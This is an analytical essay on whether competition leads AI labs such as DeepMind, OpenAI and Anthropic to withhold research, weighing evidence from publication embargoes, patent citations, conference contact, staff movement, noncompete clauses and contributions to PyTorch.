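For most of the 2010s, firms published more AI research rather than less. According to *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), companies accounted for around 10 percent of participation in AI papers on arXiv, ten times their share in other fields, and their share in AI had almost doubled in a decade. Färber and Tampakis describe another review, which found that companies wrote a growing proportion of AI papers over the same decade.

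Rivalry in machine learning may have been weaker then, particularly between 2014 and 2019, which would reconcile this with Arora and colleagues' results. Google mostly sold search advertising, Microsoft software and Amazon goods. Machine learning improved products that customers already had other reasons to choose. DeepMind earned its revenue largely by selling services to other parts of Alphabet. Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, quotes someone describing DeepMind's early premise as "you'd only be researching, it wouldn't be about making money."

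That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI now offer similar chatbots. Suppose Microsoft's patents cite Google's papers 100 times a year. With an overlap score of 0.1, those citations count as 10 rival citations. If the score rises to 0.5 because both companies now sell chatbots, they count as 50, although Microsoft uses Google's research no more than before. In the published version of their study, Arora and colleagues make the related point that firms are likely to cut research as a share of R&D when they become more sensitive to rivals using their science.

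Weaker rivalry is only one plausible explanation for the boom. Google and Facebook already competed for advertisers in the 2010s, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon competed in cloud computing. The labs also competed hard for researchers, who wanted to publish, so firms may have benefited unusually from publishing even if the harm from helping rivals was no smaller than usual. If firms take four or five years to respond to rivals, a response to the papers of the mid-2010s would barely have been visible by 2019.

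Arora and colleagues' data don't show which of these explanations is correct. A sample of listed manufacturers would normally exclude Google and Meta, which mainly sell advertising, and OpenAI, which wasn't listed in the years they studied. The machine-learning boom therefore doesn't directly contradict their results, but we can't use those results to establish how AI labs behave.

### DeepMind's new rules

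More direct evidence came in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported on changes at Google DeepMind, citing seven current and former researchers. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) includes extracts. The researchers described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before release, and authors often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made its Gemini model look bad next to others.

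One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to the wider research community (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

The embargo is well suited to limiting rivals' gains. A six-month delay matters much more to OpenAI, which may release a new model in that time, than to a drug company or a bank, which might take years to use the method. The vetting could harm non-rivals more than the embargo does, because a paper that fails it may never appear. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian start-up that builds AI tools for scientists, warns that researchers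 in many industries would lose access to DeepMind's work. She doubts that DeepMind would release a project as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. Her company is the kind that benefits from free research, which gives her an interest in the matter but also makes her a useful witness to who stands to lose.

Concern about helping rivals doesn't explain some of what the researchers described. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* notes that DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, although publishing it would presumably have hurt a competitor. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a public fight, or to give OpenAI time to fix a problem. Hiding results unflattering to Gemini protects Google's reputation with customers, whether or not another lab could learn from them.

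The account also relies on interviews, mostly anonymous, and doesn't establish how many papers DeepMind delayed or stopped. The lab's output could have fallen a long way from 2022, when it produced 12 percent of the world's most-cited AI papers, behind only Meta and the rest of Google, according to figures from the search company Zeta Alpha reported by Sifted. A count of its papers before and after the rules, broken down by subject, would be much stronger evidence. If rivalry is the reason, papers on training language models should have fallen sharply, and papers on weather or proteins should not have.

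### Less publishing without less research

In Arora and colleagues' model, a firm that fears its research will help rivals does less of it, but the AI labs are doing more. Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff, estimates that the number of research and engineering staff has grown since 2022 by about 27 percent a year at DeepMind, 97 percent at OpenAI and 152 percent at Anthropic, Nolan reports. DeepMind restricted publication while it was expanding.

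Paper counts don't show whether a company has stopped doing research or only stopped publishing it. The immediate loss to other firms may be the same in either case, but the loss to society differs because a company that keeps its findings secret may still turn them into products that customers can use.

Secrecy should make hiring harder if researchers care about publishing, and DeepMind's recent record is some evidence that it does. By Zeki's estimate, the lab hired 49 percent of the researchers and advanced engineers who took new jobs in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6 percent in 2025–26. It used to hire about 12 for every one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about two. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules, and his researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the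 lab's main attractions.

But where people went after leaving suggests that freedom to publish was not their main motive. Over the previous year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a reputation for publishing its most valuable training methods. Current and former employees told Nolan about large cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. If every leading lab restricts publication, researchers can't escape the restrictions by moving to another, so each lab loses fewer researchers by imposing them.

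### Start-ups that hardly publish

Newer companies have not filled the gap with their own papers. In July 2026, Ioannidis's team released a preprint on 317 AI companies, *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups* (a unicorn is a private company worth more than $1 billion). 许 reports that the team found 2,077 papers led by the companies' own researchers, an average of fewer than seven per company over their whole history. Of these papers, 688 were preprints that had not passed peer review.

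Even this small output came from fewer than half of the companies, and the top 5 percent, about 16 companies, received over 90 percent of the citations. OpenAI, the most cited, had around 4,500 employees, but only eight had written five or more of the papers. In 2025 the unicorns together produced about one in every thousand AI papers.

Nur Ahmed, who studies AI research at the University of Arkansas, said drug companies can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent, whereas AI companies often gain little from disclosing a technical advance. This agrees with Arora and colleagues' observation that corporate research held up best in the life sciences.

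The preprint is weaker evidence than it might seem that firms are publishing less, because most of these companies never published much. Many unicorns probably sell software built on other people's models and do little research that could become a paper. The sample also leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta, which are listed companies and have written a large share of corporate AI papers. It is also unclear how the sample was defined. The data company PitchBook counted 372 AI unicorns in March 2025, according to Fortune (2025), so Ioannidis's team must have used a narrower definition or a different source for its 317.

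A more important objection is that many AI companies no longer share their work mainly through papers. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, says that companies increasingly announce research in blog posts and technical reports, along with code or data, because peer review can take months or years. The preprint didn't count any of these. Ghosh thinks where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or trained parameters for others to check its results and build on them.

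By that standard, some companies are still fairly open. Google's Gemma 4, an open-weights model, comes from the same research and training systems as Gemini 3, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*. Other firms can adapt Gemma's trained parameters, as they can Llama 3's, which may help them more than any paper would. A rival that wants to train a better model than Gemini learns less, because it can't tell from the finished parameters how Google chose its data or which experiments failed. A company that wants outsiders to use its work but doesn't want to help its closest competitors therefore has good reason to release the model and withhold the method.

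OpenAI has also published a great deal outside machine learning, including 700 AI-generated maths papers released in October 2026 (IBTimes UK, *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research*, 2026). These papers advertise what OpenAI's models can do, but Google can't learn from a proof how to train a model that could have found it. Counting them with OpenAI's machine-learning papers would make the company appear to have become much more open, although its rivals would have gained almost nothing they could use.

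### Commercial and safety reasons for secrecy

An AI lab might withhold research for safety reasons as well as to keep it from rivals. Publishing a method for making a model more capable could help someone misuse it, or could speed up a race that leaves less time to make the technology safe. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety. Arora and colleagues' theory covers only competition. If a lab would have withheld a finding even without competitors, its decision isn't evidence that spillovers to rivals discourage publication.

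The two motives should lead to somewhat different behaviour. A lab worried about misuse would withhold dangerous details while they remained dangerous, and would want its model's weaknesses widely known once it was safe to discuss them, whereas a lab worried about competitors would withhold cheap and effective training methods while they gave it an advantage, and might hide weaknesses as well. As the researchers describe them, DeepMind's rules look mainly commercial. Six months is a long time when firms are competing to release products, but there is no obvious reason why a dangerous method would become safe in that time.

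*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and the companies that build them, is a more ambiguous case. METR's staff examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

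Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A company would give this reason if it were protecting its lead or if it thought AI was advancing too fast to be safe. In either case, it would want to keep the information from OpenAI and Google but could show it to METR, which doesn't build competing models. A company with both motives might not know which one led it to make the redactions.

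Negotiations over other evaluations are a clearer sign of commercial worry. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, describes a Reuters report based on two people who knew about the talks. They said that until at least 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators working inside the companies could publish. The companies feared losing trade secrets, and one idea under discussion was to ban evaluators from working at two labs at once. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports and usually removed only secret details.

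These redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks its research is valuable to other developers, since it would have had little reason to remove details that rivals could easily have worked out themselves. But they are not a fall in publication as Arora and colleagues measured it. Companies have rarely published internal evidence of this kind, so even a heavily redacted evaluation may tell outsiders more than they would otherwise know.

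Secrecy may not do much for safety either. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has said that AI research can speed up the development of harmful models whether companies publish it or keep it secret. A lab that withholds a method can still use it to build a more powerful model, and its competitors may then spend more to catch up.

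## Whether a patent citation shows that one firm's research helped another

Arora and colleagues treated a citation in a rival's patent as a sign that the rival had used the publishing firm's research. The citation reflects a spillover only if someone at the rival learned from the paper and the rival ended up better off because of it. But a lawyer may have found the paper after the inventors had finished, or the inventors may have read it closely but would have worked out the same method themselves a month later.

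### Who adds the references

American law requires everyone involved in a patent application, including the lawyers, to tell the patent office about any earlier work they know of that bears on whether the invention is new and not obvious. This requirement has little to do with what the inventors learned, as Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat explain in *In-Text Patent Citations* (2019). It covers a paper that a lawyer found long after the inventors had finished, but not the tools they used, a result that saved them from a dead end, or an article that convinced them the problem was worth solving.

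A court can refuse to enforce a patent if the applicant hid relevant work, but nobody gets into trouble for listing too much, so lawyers tend to list generously.

Examiners add about 40 percent of the front-page citations to other patents but only 4 or 5 percent of those to scientific papers, probably because they search mainly patent collections and have little time for each application. So a common objection to patent citations, that an examiner chose them, applies to few citations to papers. Inventors did not necessarily choose the rest, though, because the official label "applicant" also covers the firm's own lawyers and outside lawyers.

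References in the body of a patent instead save the applicant from writing out every step of the explanation that the law requires. Bryan and colleagues give the example of a cancer-drug patent in which the applicant writes that the researchers injected mice using "the technique developed by Smith (2017)", without describing the technique. Inventors usually have more control over these passages than over the front-page list, and they write them early. Only 7 percent of the in-text citations in granted patents were missing from the original application.

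Bryan and colleagues searched American patents for references to 3.4 million articles from 244 journals. They found 1.57 million citations on front pages and 1.21 million in the text. Only 24 percent of the front-page citations also appeared in the text of the same patent, and 31 percent of the in-text citations also appeared on the front page. A study that uses only front-page citations, as Arora and colleagues' does, will therefore miss more than two-thirds of the in-text citations, which are the most likely to reflect the inventors' own reading.

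Verluise and colleagues surveyed patent attorneys and found that an in-text citation was 19 to 44 percent more likely to have come from the inventor than a front-page citation supplied by the applicant. For example, if inventors supplied half of the applicants' front-page citations, they would have supplied 60 to 72 percent of the in-text citations. The size of the difference is uncertain, and it could be different for citations to papers because the survey was about citations to other patents.

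### Comparing citations with what inventors knew

When inventors also publish their work as a journal article, the article's bibliography is a fairly good record of the research they drew on. Bryan and colleagues studied 171 biotechnology patents that each had a matching article in the journal *Nature Biotechnology*. On average, an article had about 30 references, of which 6.9 also appeared in the text of the patent and 4.1 on its front page.

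Even the more complete of the two lists left out more than three-quarters of the work the same scientists had cited in their article. Some omissions are harmless, because a patent and an article can cite different papers for the same basic fact. But more than a quarter of the front pages contained none of the article's references, compared with about a tenth of the patent texts. Anyone who relied on front pages would have wrongly concluded that those patents owed nothing to the research the article cited.

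Another check is to ask firms. In 2013 Michael Roach and Wesley Cohen compared patent citations with a survey in which managers at industrial research labs estimated how many of their projects relied on public research. Front-page citations to patents from public institutions did not correlate with the managers' answers, and front-page citations to papers correlated fairly weakly. Bryan and colleagues then counted by hand the references to journals in 6,148 patents that 614 of the surveyed firms had filed between 1991 and 1993. The in-text citations matched the managers' answers better, rising steadily with reported reliance on public research.

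This is decent evidence that citations to papers are informative about use. However, it concerns public research in the early 1990s, when few firms were doing any machine learning, and it doesn't establish that citations are equally reliable when the paper comes from a competitor. Verluise and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Fadeev, which suggests that front-page citations between patents reflect strategic relationships between firms more than what individual inventors learned. If that is also true of citations to papers, the count of rivals' citations would be the least trustworthy part of the data.

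Front-page citations to science are a better indicator of a patent's value than in-text ones. Patents with more of them tend to be cited more later, and their owners are more likely to have sought protection in the United States, Europe and Japan. One likely reason is that firms search the literature harder when they have an important invention to defend.

That could distort Arora and colleagues' results. Suppose a rival cites a firm's papers more in years when the rival has especially important inventions. The firm may lose customers to those inventions whether or not its papers contributed to them, and the harm from spillovers will look larger than it is. But random errors, such as irrelevant references that lawyers add here and there, make the count a less precise measure of rivals' use, which usually makes the firm's response look weaker than it is. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

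A paper can also collect citations because it is easy to find. *Discoverability matters* (Maddi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) compared free-to-read papers in established subscription journals with papers in fully open-access journals. Patents cited the papers in subscription journals disproportionately often, even though those in fully open-access journals were at least as close to the citing patents in content. The difference in closeness was clearest for citations in the body of the patent. Papers from Google or Meta get a lot of publicity, so lawyers and inventors may cite them where a less famous paper would have done just as well, in which case citation counts will give well-known labs too much credit.

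Researchers could also read the sentence around each citation to find out why it is there. In *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles*, Li and Bu (2026) did this for the reverse case, scientific papers that cite patents. Only 746 of the 189,073 AI-related papers they screened cited a patent. They used three language models to classify each citation by purpose and found that some papers used the patented technology while others mentioned it only as background. The same approach should work for patents that cite company papers, but only for citations in the text, since a front-page list has no surrounding sentences.

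### Looking for links in the wording

An inventor may also use a paper without citing it. To find such cases, researchers compare the wording of patents and papers. Rose and colleagues trained a language model called Pat-SPECTER, which turns a document's title and abstract into a list of numbers. Documents on similar subjects get similar lists, so a researcher can look up the papers closest to a given patent, whether or not the patent cites them.

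In the easier of two tests, the model received a patent and 30 papers, five of which the patent cited. It nearly always ranked one of those five first. But the other 25 were random uncited papers, so most were presumably about unrelated topics.

The harder test was to find, among millions of papers, the one that described the same invention as a patent. The right paper was among the 1,000 closest to the patent in about three-quarters of cases, and in 90 percent of the cases where the researchers were surest that the two described the same invention. This is accurate enough to narrow a search, but far from accurate enough to show that a firm used a particular paper.

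Rose and colleagues then applied the model to 15.9 million actual citations. Only 13 percent of the cited papers were among the 1,000 most similar to the patent that cited them. The share was about 7 percentage points lower for American patents than for European ones, which fits the idea that American disclosure rules encourage lawyers to add papers of little relevance. Papers cited both on the front page and in the text were more likely to be close matches.

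Some of the other 87 percent of citations may also reflect real use. A patent on a medical scanner might use the transformer and cite Google's paper, whose abstract is about translating between languages. The model would probably give the two documents a low similarity score, even though the scanner company had used Google's invention. Comparing wording therefore works best for finding use by firms that work on the same problem as the publisher, many of them rivals, and worst for finding use in distant industries.

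Similar wording can mislead in other ways. McCarthy, Amarasiri and Gong (2026), in *Translation Readiness Index*, found that papers with a matching patent tend to describe designing and building things, whereas comparable papers without one focus more on observing and explaining. Given one paper of each type, their software scored the one with a patent higher about 77 percent of the time. So a patent and a paper may look alike partly because engineers wrote both. Two firms may also describe the same idea because both took it from a third firm.

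### Why machine learning is harder to trace

Most of these checks come from fields such as biotechnology, where a useful invention usually ends up in a patent. Useful machine-learning inventions often go unpatented. European law excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such" from patenting, and since 2014 American courts have rejected many software patents as abstract ideas. Patent counts therefore understate how much other firms use the research. They also overstate rivals' share of that use, because the large technology companies patent far more than banks or hospitals do.

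Secrecy distorts that share the other way. If OpenAI uses a published method to train its models more cheaply, outsiders can't see it, and a patent would only tell competitors about it. So the uses that hurt the publisher most may be the least likely to produce a citation. Secrecy also makes trends hard to interpret. If AI companies have become more secretive since 2022, rivals could cite fewer papers even though they use as many as before.

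Many engineers also learn a method from a software library or a blog post and never see the original paper. Once a method is familiar enough, a patent can name it without citing a source. A lawyer writing about a "transformer" in 2026 may see no more need for a reference than for a "transistor". Citation counts will therefore understate the influence of the most successful papers, and more so as the papers age. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that patent-based measures can undervalue research that spreads through open-source software.

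Companies also inflate the count because they often file several related patents and copy the list of references from one to the next. If a rival had a family of six patents, like Google's on the decoder-only transformer, and all six listed the same paper, the paper would receive six citations even if the rival's engineers had read it only once. *Reliance on Science by Inventors* (Marx and Fuegi, 2022) found that firms are less likely to recycle in-text citations, so counting those reduces the problem.

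The most recent research is barely visible in patent data. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after the firm first files it, so in early December 2026 outsiders could not yet see most applications filed since June 2025. An American applicant who isn't seeking patents abroad can keep the application secret until the office grants the patent. Front-page lists appear later still, because only granted patents have them. In-text citations appear as soon as the office publishes the application, which is partly why Bryan and colleagues recommend them for recent work. They are also available for applications that firms later abandon, which make up close to half of all applications according to research that Verluise and colleagues cite.

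A simple count of citations for 2025 and 2026 would therefore show a sharp fall in the use of corporate research even if nothing had changed. A fair comparison would count citations over the same number of years after each paper's publication, so it can't yet include papers from 2025.

In machine learning, unrecorded uses of a paper probably outnumber false citations, so patent counts are more likely to understate use by other firms than to overstate it. Suppose 100 other firms use a paper, but only ten of them cite it in a patent. Ten more firms cite it because their lawyers found it, though they never used it. A researcher would count 20 users, which is a fifth of the true number even though half of those counted are wrong.

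### Whether the other firm would have got there anyway

Even when a firm did use a paper, three things can make its gain look larger than it was.

Firms often respond to the same events, which economists call common shocks. Around 2012, faster graphics chips and a large public collection of labelled photographs made deep neural networks practical, and Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Facebook all moved into the field. In the following years Google published more papers and its competitors obtained more patents that cited them. Much of this would have happened even if the competitors had learned nothing from Google, because they were all using the same new chips and data.

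Several teams may also find the same thing at almost the same time. In December 2013, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling at the University of Amsterdam posted a paper on training a type of network that can generate new images. Less than four weeks later, three researchers at DeepMind posted essentially the same technique. A company whose patent cites the DeepMind paper may well have learned from it, but the company would still have had the Amsterdam paper if DeepMind had published nothing.

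Finally, firms choose what to read. A company already spending heavily on speech recognition will search for papers on the subject and cite a good one, but it might have succeeded with any of several others. Comparing firms that cite a paper with firms that don't therefore mixes the effect of the paper with the effect of the firm's own effort. This selection bias also makes the spillover look larger than it is.

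The methods described so far do little to rule out the possibility that readers would have found the idea elsewhere. Yue's comparison of papers by the same researcher removed differences in talent between researchers, but not this possibility. Tax credits change how much a rival invents but don't affect whether the rival could read the paper.

### Comparing twin discoveries

Simultaneous discoveries make spillovers harder to count, but they also provide a good experiment. Researchers look for pairs of papers that later papers regularly cite together, which suggests that both report the same finding, and compare how often patents cite each one. Because the content is nearly identical, any difference must come from something else, such as who published the paper or where.

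*Made in Academia* (Bikard, 2018) compared pairs of papers that reported the same discovery, one from a university and one from a company. Inventors were less likely to cite the university's paper in their patents. Bikard attributed this to inventors paying more attention to company research, which they expect to be more useful to them. If he is right, companies get some of the credit in patent citations for knowledge that a university supplied at the same time.

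Twins can also help with the harder question of how replaceable a company's research is. If half of a lab's papers had a twin within a year, then for those papers the lab gave other firms a head start of less than a year. This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Ideas that two teams reach at about the same time are often ones that others would soon have reached anyway, so a lab's twinned papers may be its most replaceable ones. On the other hand, publication prevents some twins. When Google published the transformer, any team three months from the same design presumably stopped and used Google's, and no record exists of the paper it would have written. Counting only the twins that appeared therefore makes research look less replaceable than it was.

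### Who meets whom at conferences

A different approach is to find something that brings a firm into contact with research for reasons unrelated to the research. *Like Stars* (Baruffaldi and Poege, 2024) used computer-science conferences held between 1996 and 2010. It recorded which of about 4,800 firms had sponsored each conference or presented papers there, and which papers the firms' patents cited over the next five years.

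Firms choose conferences that suit them, so Baruffaldi and Poege compared each conference with up to two others of the same year, subfield, size and quality. For example, Facebook took part in the 2009 NeurIPS conference in Vancouver, so they compared its citations to papers presented there with its citations to papers from two similar conferences it had not taken part in. They left out papers by the firm's own researchers.

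Authors still choose where to submit, and a scientist who already knows people at Facebook may pick the conference they attend. To address this, Baruffaldi and Poege used the availability of direct flights. Authors in this sample are about 7 percentage points more likely to present at a conference if they can fly there directly, and airlines don't choose routes based on which papers a firm is likely to cite. Contact that depends on direct flights should therefore be close to random, after allowing for where the firms and authors are based.

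A firm's patents cited an average of 1.7 out of every 1,000 papers in the sample. Presenting a paper at a conference where the firm took part raised this by about 1.2 per 1,000 in the simple comparison and by about 3 per 1,000 when the analysis used flights. Both effects are large relative to the average. The larger estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.7 to 5.4, so it is compatible with the smaller one.

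The gains were concentrated among firms that invested heavily. Firms that presented a single paper or only sponsored the conference showed no clear gain. The gain was about 19 citations per 1,000 papers for firms that presented five or more papers, and about 30 for firms that both sponsored the conference and presented at least one paper. This supports the view that a few well-equipped firms get most of the benefit. Baruffaldi and Poege think reputation explains much of this, because scientists talk more freely to firms that contribute something.

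The study also provides some evidence that citations reflect learning. After a conference, firms cited the same authors' earlier work more, and the firms' own later research became more similar to the papers presented there. These changes would be hard to explain if the conference only made a few titles easier for lawyers to remember.

The evidence on research that passes from one company to another is weaker. The effect seemed larger for papers with an author from another firm, but this difference was only weakly significant, and it was no longer significant once Baruffaldi and Poege controlled for the authors' productivity and gender. They also did not separate rivals from other firms.

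The study's main limitation for this question is that the firm could read all of the papers in the comparison. The study measures what a firm gains from meeting a paper's authors beyond what it could get from reading the paper, so it can't show what the firm would have lost if the paper had never appeared. An extra citation also doesn't have to mean an extra invention. An engineer who attends NeurIPS may cite a paper she heard about there even though she would otherwise have built the same product and cited a similar paper from another conference.

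### A test using delayed papers

A better test would change when competitors can read a finding, which is what DeepMind's six-month embargo does. Suppose a researcher knew when DeepMind's authors had finished each piece of work, when DeepMind released it and when each competitor first used the method. The researcher could then calculate:

dependence = extra delay in competitors' use ÷ extra delay in publication

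Suppose competitors start using promptly released methods an average of 9 months after DeepMind finishes the work, and methods held back by a six-month embargo after an average of 13 months. The embargo then delays competitors by four months, so the ratio of delay to embargo length is about 0.67. A ratio of 1 would mean that competitors can do nothing until they see the paper. If the ratio were 0, they would be getting the method some other way, perhaps by discovering it themselves, and would gain almost nothing from publication.

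The delay has to be measured from when the work is finished, because measuring from publication would miss the time before it. DeepMind has the completion dates. Outsiders could estimate some of them from patents, since a company often applies for a patent shortly before it publishes, as Google did with the transformer. McCarthy and colleagues describe an open database of roughly half a million patents matched to papers on the same invention, but it stops in 2023 and somebody would have to extend it.

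DeepMind delays the papers it considers most useful to competitors. Competitors might copy such methods unusually fast, or might already be working on them, so simply comparing these papers with papers on the weather would be misleading. One remedy is to compare changes. If competitors' use of DeepMind's generative AI research slowed by four months after the rules came in, and their use of its other research slowed by one, the embargo would account for about three months of the slowdown.

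Choosing the delays at random would be more convincing. DeepMind could hold some approved papers for three months and others for nine, which keeps the average at six. It has a reason to agree, because it may be losing researchers because of the rules and presumably doesn't know whether they slow anyone down. Failing that, an outside rule can serve the same purpose if it doesn't depend on how promising each paper is. Bryan and Ozcan used in-text patent citations to articles from 44 medical journals to study one such rule, which required research funded by the American National Institutes of Health to be free to read.

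Even with random delays, patent citations would be too rare to show whether one firm's research helped another. In Baruffaldi and Poege's data, the most involved firms cited only about 0.9 percent of papers within five years. With 200 papers in each group and five competitors, each group would have 1,000 chances for a citation and receive about nine. If the longer delay reduced nine to six, the difference could easily be due to chance. The citations would also take years to appear. If DeepMind finished a project in January 2026 and released the paper in July, and a competitor filed a patent application in January 2027, the application would become public in July 2028.

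Researchers would therefore need quicker signs of use, such as competitors' technical reports and the code of models with open weights. Outsiders can check an open model's code for a new kind of attention layer, but the code usually won't show whether the developer used a better way of selecting training data. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the code of their leading models.

Competitors can also learn about a finding during the embargo by hiring researchers who worked on it. If researchers who left DeepMind for Anthropic brought a delayed method with them, the ratio would fall towards 0, and it would look as if Anthropic had never needed DeepMind's research. The comparison would also leave out papers that fail DeepMind's vetting and never appear, and those may include the ones competitors would have wanted most.

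## How much research reaches other firms by routes that patents do not record

A researcher who leaves DeepMind for Anthropic takes what she learned with her, including results that DeepMind never published, and this transfer may not appear in any patent. Firms also learn from one another's software, from models that anyone can download and from using competitors' products. A study that counts only papers and patents could miss most of what other firms gain.

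### Staff who change employers

A paper describes what worked, but the people who did the research also know what failed, which early signs show that a training run is going wrong, and which of the paper's many settings matter. AI labs spend most of their computing budget on experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A researcher who brings this knowledge to a new employer can therefore save it a lot of money.

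The law lets people use their general skills in a new job, but not their old employer's trade secrets, such as code or internal documents. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI's staff to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. Lawsuits are a poor measure of how much knowledge moves between firms, because a firm can point to a copied file but will find it much harder to prove anything about a former employee who remembers which ideas failed.

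The best figures show where people go but give little information about what they take with them. By Nolan's figures, 60 percent of the people who left DeepMind over a year joined Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, so this route leads mostly to rivals. It also tends to favour rich firms. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Still, people move in both directions between richer and poorer labs, including from OpenAI to the French company Mistral.

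A firm that hires a researcher from a competitor may pay for some of the knowledge she brings through her salary. Suppose what she learned at DeepMind is worth $5 million to Anthropic, and Anthropic pays her $2 million more because of it. The spillover to Anthropic is then $3 million. Google, which owns DeepMind, receives none of the $2 million, but it may have benefited earlier if she accepted lower pay at DeepMind because she expected the experience to raise her pay later.

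Google uses noncompete clauses to slow the movement of staff to rival firms. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that these clauses stop some DeepMind staff, particularly those working on Gemini, from joining a rival for months after they quit. Some senior researchers spend a full year on paid leave, which one former employee called "forever in AI." Google replied that its contracts match market standards and that it uses noncompetes selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, said that DeepMind employees contacted him every week in despair over the clauses. He now leads AI work at Microsoft, which would like to hire some of these employees.

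Paid leave keeps researchers from joining a rival until much of what they know has lost its value. If a secret training method loses half its value to rivals every six months, a method worth $10 million to them today would be worth $2.5 million after a researcher's year of leave. DeepMind might also have published the method by then, since its embargo on strategic papers lasts six months. The researcher's judgement about which experiments to run would lose value more slowly.

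The paid leave also gives a rough idea of what the knowledge is worth to Google, which would be unlikely to pay senior researchers not to work for a year if it thought they had little to tell a competitor. The measure is imprecise because the clauses also discourage people from quitting, and Google may value that more than the delay.

Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, allows noncompetes if they are reasonable. California doesn't enforce them, and in 2023 it extended its ban to agreements signed elsewhere. TechRepublic reports that some researchers in Britain have considered moving to California to escape the clauses. If they do, they will take their knowledge closer to OpenAI and Anthropic.

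### Software that other firms build on

Engineers usually build neural networks with a framework, which is software that handles routine work such as calculating how to adjust millions of parameters and dividing the calculations among many chips. The two best-known frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch, came from rival companies. Google began TensorFlow as an internal project in 2011 and released it in 2015, according to *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024). Facebook, now Meta, released PyTorch in 2016. Both frameworks are open source, so anyone can use and change the code for free.

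PyTorch spread far beyond Meta. By 2022 more than 18,000 organisations had used it, according to ITPro's *Meta passes PyTorch ownership to Linux Foundation*. Meta (2025) says that 70 percent of AI research implementations use PyTorch, although it has an interest in reporting a high figure. PyTorch's founder, Soumith Chintala, wrote in *Leaving Meta and PyTorch* (2025) that it was in production at "virtually every major AI company." The PyTorch Foundation's *The Open Language of AI* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple among its users.

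These firms contribute very little of the code. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, collected every change to PyTorch's public code between April 2020 and September 2023 and inferred contributors' employers from their email addresses and online profiles. The table shows some of the companies.

| Company | Contributors | Code changes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1,402 | 52,851 |
| NVIDIA | 65 | 4,028 |
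| Google | 44 | 1,614 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 1,473 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 41 |
| ByteDance | 6 | 8 |

OpenAI made fewer than one change to PyTorch for every thousand that Meta made. This comparison is somewhat misleading, since OpenAI's engineers may have used personal accounts, and OpenAI also released Triton, a programming tool that PyTorch now uses. Even so, Meta paid for most of PyTorch, which its competitors rely on.

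As with the transformer, the competitors' gain depends on what they would have used instead. OpenAI could have used TensorFlow, so its gain from Meta's work on PyTorch is the engineering time it saved by using the better framework.

Meta gave up sole control of PyTorch in September 2022, when it moved the project to a non-profit foundation with a board that included NVIDIA, AMD, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The code was free both before and after the move, so Yue and Nagle could study the effect of control separately from the effect of access.

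They expected chipmakers to respond most. A chipmaker has to write a lot of code to make PyTorch run well on its chips, and under the old arrangement Meta could have dropped support for those chips later. This is the hold-up problem that Jiao and colleagues think discourages suppliers from investing in AI. A firm that only uses PyTorch in its own products faces much less of this risk.

The results fit that prediction. A typical contributor from a chipmaker was active in about 10 percent of months before the change and about 20 percent in the year after it. Yue and Nagle's estimates imply that the rate doubled, but they report a 47 percent increase, mainly because they divide by the later rate instead of the earlier one. Contributors from other outside companies became slightly less active. Meta's participation rose during the transition and then dropped sharply, so PyTorch gained only a little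 overall.

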